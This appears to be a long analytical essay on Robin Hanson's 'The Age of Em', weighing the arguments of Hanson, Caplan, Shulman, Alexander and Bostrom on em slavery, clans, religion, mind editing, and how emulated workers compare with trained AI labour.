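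Another commenter thinks the legal arrangement might hardly matter, because if pain makes workers more productive, competition will favour free ems who hire someone to inflict it on them. A reply in the same discussion points out that 10,000 years of farming put people under strong selection, with slavery possible throughout, and that most wild animals aren't constantly in pain. Pride is cheaper than either pain or pay. Hanson observes that threats of pain don't motivate today's few hundred most productive people, and owners gave some skilled slaves status as well as money. An employer with a surplus of 5% can afford a title more easily than a raise, provided that the em doesn't lose its pride on learning that it is property. (An employer who could control an em's feelings directly might need none of these methods.)

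Debt can also come close to slavery. Hanson says that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat coercion as a way of making a worker's alternatives worse, and find that workers with better alternatives are coerced less. An em's alternative is to run on other hardware. An indebted em can bargain over hours and pay if it can move to a rival's computers and take its debt with it, but not if its lender can refuse to release the em's data. A forecast of how ems live should represent this right to leave, whether or not ems are legally free.

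### Sympathy or efficiency?

Caplan and Hanson disagree about why most people today aren't slaves. By Hanson's account, Caplan believes that sympathy, even between strangers, has a huge influence on how people treat each other. Hanson thinks research on law shows that who wins usually depends on efficiency, with sympathy having a real but minor influence. He also thinks research on slavery shows that owners wouldn't have earned much more by treating slaves in complex jobs more harshly.

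Caplan graded this summary in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It. He agrees that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers earn their employers, because free workers can threaten to quit. He denies that most of the world would be enslaved if people lacked sympathy, because that would take many major wars ending in total defeat. He also thinks owners treated artisan and city slaves better because they couldn't measure what these slaves were capable of, which is close to Hanson's explanation. He thinks ems are different because their makers control them without winning a war and can measure them exactly. He expects humans to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters.

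If efficiency keeps people free, it should do so through ransom, because a slave who would gain more from freedom than the owner would lose can, in principle, buy it at a price that suits both. Such gains were available in the South. By one calculation from Fogel and Engerman's figures, coercion on plantations cost slaves the equivalent of $84 million in 1850, of which all but $10 million was a net loss to the Southern economy. Yet few slaves could buy their way out. By the Civil War, seven states had banned owners from freeing slaves without the legislature's approval, partly because free black communities made it easier for others to escape. Slave states also subsidised the owner's cost of control, m, by making poor white men serve in slave patrols.

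Competition wasn't about to end American slavery either; it took a war and a change in the law. *The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch 2018) puts the average return on owning slaves at 6 to 8% a year, about what other investments paid. If slaves had become less profitable, their price would have fallen until owning them paid again.

On this evidence, Caplan is right that efficiency alone wouldn't free ems who were legally property. Hanson is right about how owners would treat most of them, because owners paid slaves who did skilled work even in the South, where the law entirely favored owners. An owned em doing a complex job might live much like an indebted one.

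Some owners would not try to maximise output. Adam Smith thought slave labour was the most expensive kind, and that people kept slaves because they love to dominate others. Bradley Hansen disputes Hanson's claim that white men fathered only 1 to 2% of slave babies, citing interviews in which as many as 10% of former slaves said their father was white. Competition would make cruelty expensive for a firm, but it would do less to restrain a rich human who owned a few ems and didn't need them to earn anything.

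Caplan's comparison with video games is weaker than his historical argument, because ems could plead, argue and sue, and some would be copies of people the judge had met. Ems would also sympathize with each other. McCluskey notes that ems running a thousand times faster than humans would mostly have em managers, who would feel for their workers as human managers do. He asks why an em would care about its own future if it thought the experiences of ems didn't matter. Human indifference might therefore matter less once ems ran most workplaces, unless the managers' fear of their owners outweighed their sympathy for their workers.

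### What the first volunteers would expect

Caplan assumes that humans can choose whom to copy. But Hanson thinks the first volunteers would expect decent treatment, because early scans would be fatal. He pictures them as well-paid people at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Scans of the most promising young children would soon follow, and their parents would presumably have to agree.

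Before agreeing to be scanned, a successful surgeon with twenty good years ahead could ask for a share of what all the copies earn, a limit on their hours, and the right to move to another company's hardware. These terms would be hard to enforce. Once the scan has destroyed the surgeon's brain, the person who signed the contract may be legally dead, and the em can sue only if a court accepts it as a person, which Caplan's first step rules out. A cautious volunteer would leave the rights to the scan with a living relative or a trust that could sue on the em's behalf. Firms would also have a reason to keep their promises while they needed volunteers, but less reason once they had enough good scans.

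Some of the first ems may not have bargained over terms such as working hours, because they could be copies of people who died decades earlier. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that many could be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains.

Even a well-protected volunteer could lose control of a copy. Hanson warned in 1994 that an em who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". He concedes in his review of slavery that if the law allowed it, copies of a single productive em could fill an entire slave sector, even if few people had agreed to such a life. He expects ems to guard against theft, perhaps by living in bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct and by avoiding travel over communication lines without strong encryption.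 He told io9 that some ems would let anyone copy them and would do any task they were given. An employer who could use one of these ems for the price of the hardware would have less reason to steal another, unless the job needed a skill that none of the willing ems had.

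## Would family, friendship and religion persist?

In many of Hanson's social forecasts, a human need survives and copying changes how ems meet it. For example, some of the ems who let anyone copy them might be lovers. The chapter summaries of his book call them "open-source em lovers", and he expects them to set a minimum standard for romance, since nobody would have to settle for worse. He also expects few children, many couples, enormous clans, and more religion than rich countries have today.

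### Children, sex and couples

Children would be rare because copying an adult is cheaper than raising a child. A child would use hardware for about twenty years before it could start work. If a million copies of the grown child shared that cost, each would cover about ten minutes of hardware time. Employers could therefore afford to raise a few very promising children, and would need only a few. Hanson thinks these children would be like celebrities, because so many later copies would know the details of their lives.

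Ems might also want children for their own sake. Hanson guessed in 1994 that this desire could be the hardest human value to change. But few ems could afford to act on it. An em that earns 1.2 times its hardware cost has a fifth of that cost left over, so five such ems would have to pool their entire surplus to run one child at their own speed. A child run at a tenth of that speed would be cheaper, but its parents would experience 180 years before it turned eighteen. The desire for children would raise wages only if nearly all capable workers refused to be copied unless they could have children.

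Ems don't need sex to reproduce, and employers might want to suppress a drive that takes time and attention. But Hanson points out that eunuchs have often wanted to marry, and he doubts that early ems would lose something so deep in human nature. If employers wanted more men than women, or the reverse, he suggests that members of the sex in less demand could run slowly and speed up to meet their partners. An em earning 1.2 times its hardware cost couldn't support a partner who ran all day without working, but it could support one who ran two hours in every 24. That partner would age one year while the worker aged twelve.

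### What clans and teams would do

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even their identical twins. Clans would take over much of what families once did in finance, law and politics and also negotiate wages and buy goods for their members.

Lending shows how this could work. Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could refuse credit to every copy of a person if one copy had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the whole clan. Either way, a clan would have good reason to make sure its members repaid. Fewer defaults would make hardware slightly cheaper. In the growth example, hardware has to earn about 83% of its price each year, 48% to pay savers and 35% to cover the fall in its price. If lenders wanted another five percentage points to cover defaults, ems would have to earn 6% more to pay for their hardware. Output would be about 6% lower,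 so it would reach any given level less than two months later.

Members of a clan of copies may not be loyal to each other, since two copies with the same memories may still want the same job. Hanson wrote in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He later argued that competition would favour personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves, so a brilliant engineer who dislikes people like herself might found only a small clan.

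Loyalty within clans would also lead to nepotism. A manager might favour applicants from her own clan, and experts might vouch for each other because they were copies of the same person. Hanson thinks this would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is now, and that ems would need strong policies against it. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics in many firms and cities, leading to costly lobbying and policy changes. Family feeling is most likely to affect the growth rate through politics, because a coalition that controls permits can slow construction for as long as it holds power.

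Friendship would matter most in jobs that employ thousands of copies of the same team. Hanson expects the members of such a team to start together, end or retire together, almost never break up, and find most of their friends within the team. In more specialised jobs, colleagues would come and go. Keeping friends together can be worthwhile even if one of them is a weak worker. If one member of a team of ten produces 30% less than the best replacement would, keeping that member lowers the team's output by 3%. A model should therefore represent friendship if it forecasts staff turnover, but can omit it if it only forecasts how much cooling the hardware needs.

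### Farmers and foragers

Hanson's forecast of a religious revival rests partly on a theory of history, which he explains in the *Introduction* and opening chapters of *The Age of Em*. For most of human existence, people foraged in bands of about 20 to 50, shared big game, and disapproved of bragging and open dominance. Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, required people to stay in one place, plan ahead, respect property and accept rank. Much of this felt wrong to people with forager instincts. Hanson thinks farming cultures overcame these instincts through stronger pressure to conform and through religions whose gods enforced moral rules. His 2010 post *Fear Made Farmers*, reprinted in Arjun Panickssery's *Our Past*, also emphasises greater self-control.

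On this theory, social pressure works less well on rich people because they have less to fear from defying it. Industry has made people richer, so their values have drifted back toward those of foragers. People in poor nations today place more value on conformity, religion, marriage, patriotism and hard work, while people in rich nations place more on tolerance, leisure, nature and self-direction. Most ems would earn close to subsistence wages, so Hanson expects them to move back toward farmer values, except in their attitudes to sex.

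In his review on Bet On It, Caplan objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, and that rich people and societies tend to be socially liberal but economically conservative. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had cited studies of nations and had explained what he meant by conservative. Both could be right, because a pattern across countries needn't hold among people within one country. The comparison across countries is more relevant to a whole society of poor ems, but it is weak evidence about how people from a rich society change when they become poor. Hanson told Andy Fitch, in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that linking foragers and farmers to today's liberals and conservatives is "certainly questionable", though plausible enough.

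Em poverty would also differ from a farmer's. Hanson's ems have little money to spare, but they don't have to go hungry, fall ill or die unexpectedly. If fear made farmers devout, ems would have fewer reasons to be afraid, although they might still worry about losing their hardware or having their minds stolen.

The history of work is another difficulty for the theory. In many countries, people came to accept the open ranking of modern workplaces while growing richer and less religious. Hanson credits schools with much of this acceptance, which suggests that employers can get disciplined workers without religion.

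Evidence on wealth and religion is mixed. Chapman University's *Is There a New Religious Revival* (2026) reports that over half of Europeans under 40 identify with no religion, but it also reports signs of a revival. In the United States, according to the description of the podcast *Is there a new Religious Revival* (2026), newer surveys often find that graduates are more likely to attend church than people with only a high school education. Attendance is not the same as belief, but a simple link between wealth and unbelief would predict the opposite. If the pattern holds, ems might be religious because employers copied educated people, and the ems' poverty might have little to do with it.

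### Are religious and married people better workers?

Hanson's other argument that religion would persist depends on which people are copied. In passages collected in Broncobilli's *rituali e religione* (2016), he cites research finding that religious people are happier, healthier and more productive, earn more, and are more likely to get and stay married. He also expects ems to be married, because married people tend to be more productive.

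Married men earn more than single men on average, and economists have long disputed how much of the difference marriage causes. Some of it is selection, since a man with good prospects may find it easier to marry. As with personality, an employer deciding whom to copy doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Suppose half of all people are inclined to marry, and that they are on average a fifth of a standard deviation more productive than everyone else. Among the most productive one in a million, about 73% would be inclined to marry, even if marriage had no effect on productivity.

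Whether marriage makes someone a better worker matters after the scan, because a scan of one spouse doesn't include the other. An em copied from a married man would remember his wife and might miss her badly. If being married makes him a better worker, an employer should copy the couple together or help him find someone new. If he was simply a good worker who happened to marry, the employer could leave her out and would lose only the work his grief prevented. Religion raises the same issue, since a scan includes a person's faith but not their congregation.

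Some benefits of religion might not apply to ems. Religious people smoke less and exercise more, but this would matter little to a worker without a biological body. Kenworthy (2022), in *Religion*, writes that religion reduces crime by encouraging people to follow norms, and that religious people tend to be happier. Happiness might still help an em work. But clans that had to pay for their members' crimes would already watch them closely, so a lender would gain less from choosing a religious borrower.

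Hanson also mentions evidence against his forecast. More religious regions are less innovative, and religious individuals hold views less favourable to innovation. He thinks innovation would matter less to an em economy than to ours, because more of its growth would come from adding workers and machines. But in his growth model, most of the fast growth comes from computers getting cheaper, which requires much innovation. Few ems would design computers, however, so ems in other jobs could be religious even if chip designers were not.

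Age is a simpler reason to expect religious ems. Hanson expects most ems to have lived for at least 50 subjective years, and religious feeling tends to strengthen with age, especially at retirement. Large families have also helped some religions grow. In 1994 Hanson noted that the Hutterites, an American religious group, had averaged nine children per family for a century. But religions couldn't grow this way among ems, which multiply when somebody pays to copy them.

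Religious doctrine could also limit who becomes an em. Christians would have to decide whether copies share each other's sins, and whether an em sins by making a spur that it expects to sin. Hanson thinks the major religions would adapt, as they have for thousands of years. But if a religion treated a fatal scan or the end of a spur as suicide, few of its members would probably be among the first ems, and those who were might demand expensive promises of retirement.

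Rituals such as group singing could return even if religious belief didn't. Hanson argues that moving or singing together shows people that they share feelings and know each other well. A Patheos post describes an experiment in which groups that sang in time with each other earned an average of $5.57, compared with $4.90 for groups that sang out of time. The synchronised singers were no happier, but they were more likely to feel that they were on the same team. This 14% gain in a small experiment may not carry over to an office, particularly if the workers have been friends for decades. But fifteen minutes of singing takes up only 2% of a twelve-hour working day, so even a much smaller gain could make up for the lost time.

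Worship would have little effect on growth. If ems took an hour a week for it from an 84-hour working week, output in Hanson's example would be about 1.3% lower and would reach any given level eleven days later. Worship would matter much more to a forecast of what ems do with their free time.

Even a reliable correlation might predict the religion of particular ems poorly. A reader reviewing Hanson's book on Hardcover argues that if most ems are copies of a few hundred people, those people's peculiarities matter more than overall trends. If one clan did a fifth of all work, its founder's faith could affect the religious life of ems more than any average tendency among religious workers.

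### Copies that would die for their clan

Family loyalty could be much stronger than Hanson expects. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He compared these groups to social insects in the abstract of a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

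Much of their advantage comes from deleting copies freely. People work best when they are rested and undistracted, so a clan could save a member in that state, load a copy for a short task, delete it afterward, and load another. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The plumber's spurs do something similar, but they are promised retirement, which eventually takes up most of the hardware. A clan whose copies accepted deletion could do the same work with about a sixth or a seventh of the hardware.

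Starting each task fresh would be a one-time gain, but Shulman thinks superorganisms could also keep improving. They could try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the most productive and delete the rest. Deleting copies after a short time would stop their values from drifting apart. A clan that developed a better worker could then limit copying to avoid driving down its own wages, without needing a court to restrain the copies.

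An em could accept this for several reasons. Some people think they survive if a copy with the same memories and character carries on. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might fear death but still sacrifice themselves, as soldiers do for their country. Even a selfish em would have some reason to encourage loyalty among its copies. If it expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other.

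Shulman argues that when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for that hardware. Ems that cared mainly about themselves could then no longer afford to run. Countries might ban superorganisms, but they would risk falling behind countries that allowed them.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that property rights and contracts could achieve most of these gains. Before a mind is copied, it can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can't pay for more. He also thinks shared values are hard to maintain. Species and organisations often enforce loyalty in small groups, but much less in large ones. Copies that learn different jobs can't merge what they have learned, and a clan that keeps restarting one version of a worker keeps its copies from specialising. Humans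 are already well adapted to loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce their mental agility.

A commenter on the post adds that shared values aren't enough to make copies sacrifice themselves for one another, since a thousand copies who all believe that the individual comes first won't do it.

Hanson's reply works well against the idea that superorganisms would grow until one ruled the world, but less well against a clan of ordinary size. Someone has to enforce a contract under which a copy agrees to end, because the copy may change its mind when the time comes. If enforcement costs 3% of output, a clan whose members end willingly can undercut one that relies on contracts, unless their loyalty makes them at least 3% less productive. Nobody knows which loss would be larger. Hanson's forecast already partly agrees with Shulman's, since he expects most ems at any one time to be willing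 spurs.

If superorganisms won, economists could no longer forecast wages from the pay that makes a copy's life worth living for that copy, because the clan would decide which copies to run and for how long. The clan's aims would also determine how much it saved.

War might change more. Hanson thinks ems would still fear the destruction war causes, even if they didn't fear death. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat it as another round of deletions and replace the dead as it built new hardware with the resources it had captured.

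## Could copying and editing minds remove the human features?

A clan that ends its copies freely can get around some human needs without editing any minds. Its workers still get tired, but the clan can replace a tired copy with a rested one. If engineers could also edit minds, they might remove tiredness itself, along with love, boredom and any other trait employers didn't find useful.

### Rest, sleep and holidays

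According to a passage from Hanson's book quoted in *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016), mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute of work, and rest restores about 1% per minute. An em that works for an hour therefore finishes 6% below its best and needs six minutes to recover, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day.

An employer who replaces the tired copy after an hour doesn't pay for those six minutes, so each hour of hardware yields 10% more work. In the growth example, this would raise output by about 11%, less than three months' growth.

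But the new copy remembers nothing of the past hour. If it needs six minutes to read its predecessor's notes, the employer gains nothing by swapping copies instead of letting the first one rest. Swapping therefore helps only when work comes in short, separate pieces, and Hanson expects firms to design many em tasks to last about an hour.

Sleep and leisure take up much more time than breaks. Alexander imagines a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember one day's patients on the next. The surgeon sleeps for one night, and the hospital saves a copy. Whenever a working copy gets tired, it finishes its operation and the hospital replaces it with a new copy of the rested surgeon, so no copy has to sleep. For an em that would otherwise work twelve hours in every twenty-four, this halves the hardware needed for each hour of work. Removing breaks too raises the saving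 to a factor of about 2.2, within the two to three that Hanson estimates for spurs.

For holidays, Alexander suggests keeping one "trunk" em that is on holiday every day. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. All of them remember a life of constant holidays, yet 99.9% of the firm's ems are at work. (The 24 hours are too many. If performance kept falling by 0.1% a minute, an em that never paused would produce nothing after 17 hours.)

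Alexander also suggests running an em a thousand times faster during its week off, so that it returns to work ten minutes later. Hardware cost rises with speed, so those ten minutes cost as much as a week at normal speed. The speedup therefore helps only an employer who can't spare the worker for a week.

These methods reduce the cost of meeting human needs, but the ems still have those needs. The trunk em has to enjoy its holidays, and its copies have to accept being deleted. A forecast of what an hour of surgery costs could therefore leave out sleep, but it would still have to represent how the surgeons feel about being deleted.

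Copies also lose what they learn when they end. Suppose an em that kept its memories became 5% more productive each year. After 14 years it would do about twice as much per hour as a copy loaded from the original save, enough to cancel the saving from skipping sleep and leisure. A clan can reduce this loss by letting one em work and sleep normally, and making each morning's copies from that one. Copies of a surgeon, for example, would then have that one em's growing experience, but not the experience from thousands of operations that other copies had performed. In jobs that depend on long experience or on knowing particular clients, many ems would still have to live whole human days, including sleep and leisure.

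### Alexander's path to an economy without human purposes

Alexander thinks mind tweaks would go much further than Hanson expects. A drug reaches the whole brain and body, whereas a tweak could change one region of an em's brain, and an em has no body to harm. Researchers could test a tweak on thousands of copies of one person and reload any that died.

Employers might begin by suppressing ems' sexual desire, which Hanson also thinks is possible. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expects it to happen almost as soon as the em era begins.

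Stimulants such as Adderall would come next. Their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which matter little if an employer can restore a worker from a backup. Alexander expects employers to keep every em on improved stimulants all the time. An employer would raise the dose if an em got distracted from its work, for example by thinking about philosophy while drafting contracts.

The last step is control of the brain's reward centres, the regions that produce pleasure and motivation. Alexander argues that an em who could switch on its own reward would no longer need leisure. If its employer controlled the reward instead, the em might never want to think about anything except its current task, a condition he considers more abject than slavery.

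Reward control would probably change what an em will accept more than how well the em works. The contract lawyer wanted $12,000 a year when her hardware cost $10,000. An employer who could make her content with any pay could save the other $2,000, but would still have to decide when to reward her. She might not finish any contracts if she controlled her own rewards, and she might finish them quickly and badly if the employer rewarded her for each one.

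Alexander thinks that fully edited ems would differ little from machines in what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company making electric car batteries that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. Investment algorithms then replace the shareholders, and trucks carrying raw materials to other factories replace customers who drove their children to football. If every company did the same, the economy could grow enormously without serving any human purpose.

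Editing the workers would not be enough to produce this economy, since their owners might still be human. In *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up to his review, Alexander concedes that humans should remain the "stockholders of last resort". People finance the first companies, which buy from and invest in others, so each company should ultimately serve somebody's wishes. He thinks these wishes could still get lost by accident. If a hundred companies stood between a mine and its human owners, and each passed on 99% of the wishes it received, only about 37% would reach the mine. Two companies might also start trading steel for mining robots in a loop that nobody needed.

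Editing ems would also affect a growth forecast, because ems who want only to finish their current task would not buy extra time to run, and more of the demand would have to come from the owners.

### Can engineers remove what employers don't want?

Hanson argues that breaks and wandering minds make workers more productive, and he replies to Alexander that love and sex help people form and keep useful relationships. Human habits and mental abilities arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to discard them. He doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early em era, but he offers no assurances about the long term.

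The point about breaks is weaker than it looks, because an employer can often replace a tired copy and motivation may affect tiredness more than Hanson allows. Trougakos and Hideg's *Momentary work recovery* (2009), one of the two works his book cites for its figures on rest, lists motivation to perform among the things that might change how breaks affect workers. In an experiment described by Medical Xpress (2024), researchers gave some participants in a reaction-time test increasingly hard goals, from 450 milliseconds down to 350. These participants reacted about 10% faster than people given a fixed goal in an earlier experiment. They also reported less mind-wandering and didn't slow down as the test went on. A tweak that kept an em motivated might therefore let it work longer between breaks.

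But in a reaction test, only attention to the task at hand helps, so the test can't show what a lawyer would miss if her mind never wandered from the clause she was reading. Hanson's argument about wandering minds is therefore stronger than his argument about breaks, at least for jobs that partly involve noticing what needs to be done.

Hanson (2016) also argues that brains are too complicated to redesign. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, he compares the brain to decades-old financial software for which only the object code survives, which is the version a computer runs, without the names and comments that help programmers understand it. An engineer can change any part of this code but will struggle to find a change that improves it.

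Smigrodzki replied that brains are minor variations on one design, have distinct parts, and organise themselves using fairly few principles. He pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass large parts of the nervous system and move a limb. Hanson answered that this one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software.

Hanson's comparison is a stronger argument against redesigning minds than against adjusting them. Doctors prescribed useful psychiatric drugs long before anyone understood how they worked, and an employer could likewise keep any tweak that raised output. Even a small improvement could spread quickly. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander notes that if a tweak let an em do the same work with 10% less computing, its copies could take over an industry while paying 5% of their wages to the researchers who found it.

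### Bostrom on leisure and consciousness

Competition might remove human traits even if nobody intended it to. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg connects Alexander's Ascended Economy with an earlier paper by Nick Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that can pay specialised programs to do parts of their thinking. If the programs are cheaper, minds that insist on doing all their own thinking will fall behind. The economy could become a network of trading programs that is very intelligent as a whole but contains no conscious mind. Bostrom presents this only as a possibility.

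Bostrom also worried about play, art, humour and other activities that make life enjoyable. Humans may have evolved some of them partly to show off their health and talent to mates and allies. If future minds could prove their abilities with less time and effort, the ones that spent all their time working could outcompete the rest. He thought that preventing this might require a single decision-making power at the top of the world order.

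Bostrom's concerns about losing leisure and losing consciousness depend on different assumptions about the brain. Leisure could disappear even if nobody could edit a mind, because employers could copy people who don't want any. Consciousness would be harder to lose through copying, since every scanned person presumably has it. For the economy to lose it, so much thinking would have to move from ems to other software that running ems for the rest was no longer worth the hardware. An em that uses a calculator already moves some of its thinking this way. But if Hanson is right that engineers can't separate a brain into useful parts, they would have to build the replacement software from scratch.

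### How quickly would employers find useful tweaks?

Hanson's forecast depends on many tweaks to ems. If each of the 1,000 useful tweaks he expects raised output by only 0.1%, and none interfered with the others, together they would multiply output by 2.7. According to Peter McCluskey's review of Hanson's book, Hanson accepts that tweaks might improve ems fairly quickly, at most doubling their IQ, but expects diminishing returns after that. McCluskey considers it one of the book's most uncertain assumptions that ems will long resist dramatic redesign.

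Testing a tweak would take little hardware time compared with the work it could add. Suppose a firm wants to know whether a tweak raises output by 1%, and copies doing the same week's work differ in output by about 10%. Comparing 1,800 tweaked copies with 1,800 ordinary ones would be enough to detect the difference. The test would use about 69 years of em hardware time and, at a thousand times human speed, take ten minutes. If the firm employs a million ems, a successful tweak would add the equivalent of 10,000 em-years of work annually. Even if only one tweak in 140 worked, the firm would recover the time spent on testing within a year.

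Some harm would take longer to appear. A tweak that improved concentration might ruin an em's judgement after twenty years. But the firm could check for that in about a week, and 18 copies in each group would be enough to detect a 10% loss of output.

Measuring the work could be the harder part. A firm running a trial can count contracts, but it may not notice that its edited lawyers have stopped warning clients about risks nobody asked them to consider. To find out, it might have to compare whole teams, including their clients, over several subjective years. Employers would therefore probably edit ems in routine jobs long before they edited managers or inventors.

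Speed is the greatest difficulty for Hanson's view. Chip designers have to wait for factories, but an em neuroscientist experiments on software that can run as fast as the neuroscientist does. At a thousand times human speed, the year or two of the em era would allow one or two thousand years of research. Ems would stay close to human only if scientists who could inspect every cell and repeat any experiment still failed to redesign the brain. They could fail if copies of the same few scientists kept having the same ideas, or if the problem is as hard as Hanson believes. Laws could also restrict the experiments, though researchers would need only one clan willing to take part.

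### How long would a human-based forecast last?

If redesigning ems takes R years of research, and the researchers run at s times human speed, a forecast that relies on human minds lasts about

T = R / s

calendar years after research at that speed begins.

| Research needed to redesign ems | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | What this means for Hanson's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 18 days | It may be out of date before the em economy settles down |
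| 500 years | 6 months | It covers a quarter to half of the em era |
| 2,000 years | 2 years | It covers the whole era |

The formula leaves out any delay before fast ems become affordable, which would keep a human-based forecast valid for longer. It also leaves out research done before ems exist, including research by general AI, which would make the forecast fail sooner.

Hanson's forecast is useful only if redesigning minds is hard enough to take centuries of research. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation as a platform for creating safe Artificial General Intelligence*, call brain emulation "not a stable resting point", which fits the shorter estimates better. These estimates are all uncertain, because nobody has yet tried to redesign a mind they could copy and inspect.

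Forecasts of ems' love affairs could fail within days, since existing drugs can suppress sexual desire. Forecasts that depend on curiosity or friendship at work should last much longer, because employers who removed either would risk losing output.

Growth forecasts are less sensitive to such edits, since removing the need for rest would raise output only once. Edits that kept making ems more productive would affect growth more: in Hanson's growth example, a 10% yearly gain in output per em would add about 11 percentage points to growth for as long as it continued. The forecast that wages will fall close to the cost of hardware could hold even if all the social forecasts failed, because an em with no wishes of its own would still need a computer to run on.

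## How much does an emulated worker differ from a general AI worker?

An em whose employer had edited out its wishes would be close to what most people mean by an AI worker. Caplan argues on Bet On It that Hanson "greatly overstates the difference" between an economy of ems and one of general AI, because employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find.

The table lists eight ways ems would differ from today's trained AI and what an economist would have to change to turn a model of ems into a model of trained AI.

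| Difference | Ems | Trained AI | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copies of perhaps 1,000 people | Copies of a few leading systems | Fewer distinct minds |
| Speed | Often a thousand times human speed | Whatever speeds providers offer | None, if the model counts work done |
| Cost | Thousands of chips per worker | About a cent for a short task | Lower hardware cost |
| Ease of redesign | Small mind tweaks at first | A better version every few months | Faster growth in output per worker |
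| Origin of goals | The scanned person | Training and instructions | A new term in the wage equation |
| Memory of a human life | Complete | None | A different share of jobs reserved for humans |
| Ownership | Free, indebted or owned | Owned by a company | Worker's share of income drops to zero |
| Legal standing | Up to the courts | None | No right to refuse work |

Most of these changes only put a new number into an old equation. Goals and legal standing do more, because they decide whether a worker's own wishes affect its price. The wage Hanson described for ems has three parts:

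w = h + t + e

Here h is hardware, t is training and e is the extra pay that gets ems to compete for a job. For trained AI the sum becomes

p = h + t + m

where p is the price of the work and m is the provider's markup. To estimate e, a forecaster has to know what ems want and whether they can refuse. To estimate m, the forecaster has to know how many companies sell a system that is nearly as good. The contract lawyer keeps the $2,000 a year that she earns beyond her hardware cost. If an AI lawyer earned the same surplus, the company that owned it would keep the money.

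Markups on simple work already look small. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 language models eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table. The two most accurate models got 82.5% right and cost less than 25 cents for 20 attempts, while an experiment might pay a person 25 cents for each correct answer. A cheaper model from one of the same companies got 78% right and cost about three cents for 20 attempts. A provider can't charge much extra for a slightly better model when a rival product does almost as well for an eighth of the price. Hanson expected competition between clans to work the same way.

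Trained AI is also much easier to improve than ems. Accuracy on the same tasks rose by 21 percentage points between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.4, released the following March. Employers of ems would have to search for useful tweaks to a brain they didn't design. A model of AI labour therefore needs a term for rising output per worker, which Hanson could mostly leave out.

Caplan is right about growth, but not for the reason he gives. The growth equations work for either kind of worker, docile or not. He is less right about income, because an em, unlike a trained AI, might keep part of what it earns.

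### Trained AI came first

*The Age of Em* wrongly predicted that ems would arrive while other AI was less than halfway to human ability. By 2026, trained AI was writing software and doing economic research, while the best brain emulations were of flies.

Hanson mentioned on Overcoming Bias that a minority of futurists thought AI would progress so fast that ems would look "too slow and inefficient" beside it. He told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that his book analyses what happens if ems are "the first kind of cheap human level AI". The analysis could still be correct about that case, but it is no longer a forecast of what comes next.

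If general AI arrives before ems, it could prevent an em economy, not just delay it. In Hanson's growth model, wages fall to the hardware cost of the cheapest machine that can do the job. Suppose an AI lawyer runs on one chip and an em lawyer needs 4,000. When chip prices halve, both become cheaper, but the em still costs 4,000 times as much. The earlier estimate that ems might become affordable in thirty years or so assumed they would compete with humans. For ems to compete with AI, engineers would have to reduce the number of chips an em needs, and getting from 4,000 to one would take about twelve halvings.

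Ems could still find work that AI does badly, or serve customers who want someone with a human past. People might also have themselves scanned because they hope to survive, and pay for the hardware out of savings. Ems like that would live more like retirees than like the workers in the busy cities of Hanson's book.

Hanson hasn't given up the scenario, and in 2026 he gave a talk under the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. He has been slower than many to treat AI as urgent. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought it was too early to devote much effort to the risks of AI, because people would understand the problem better later.

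His advice on losing jobs to machines applies whether the machines are emulations or other AI, because it depends on how many jobs are lost and how quickly. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he proposes splitting a fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims. One pays out if automation suddenly takes most jobs, which a contract could define as labour-force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. The other pays out if that doesn't happen. Workers would buy the first claim and investors the second.

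Hanson puts the cost of insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk at about $300 a year, but that policy would replace only one year's wages. If capital earned 48% a year, as savers would demand in the growth example, a payout of $62,500 would bring in $30,000 every year, and insuring for that amount would cost about $625 a year. These prices assume that investors think the risk is small, as Hanson wrote that most still did. If investors came to expect a 10% chance each year, the prices would rise tenfold.

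### What survives when the workers are AI

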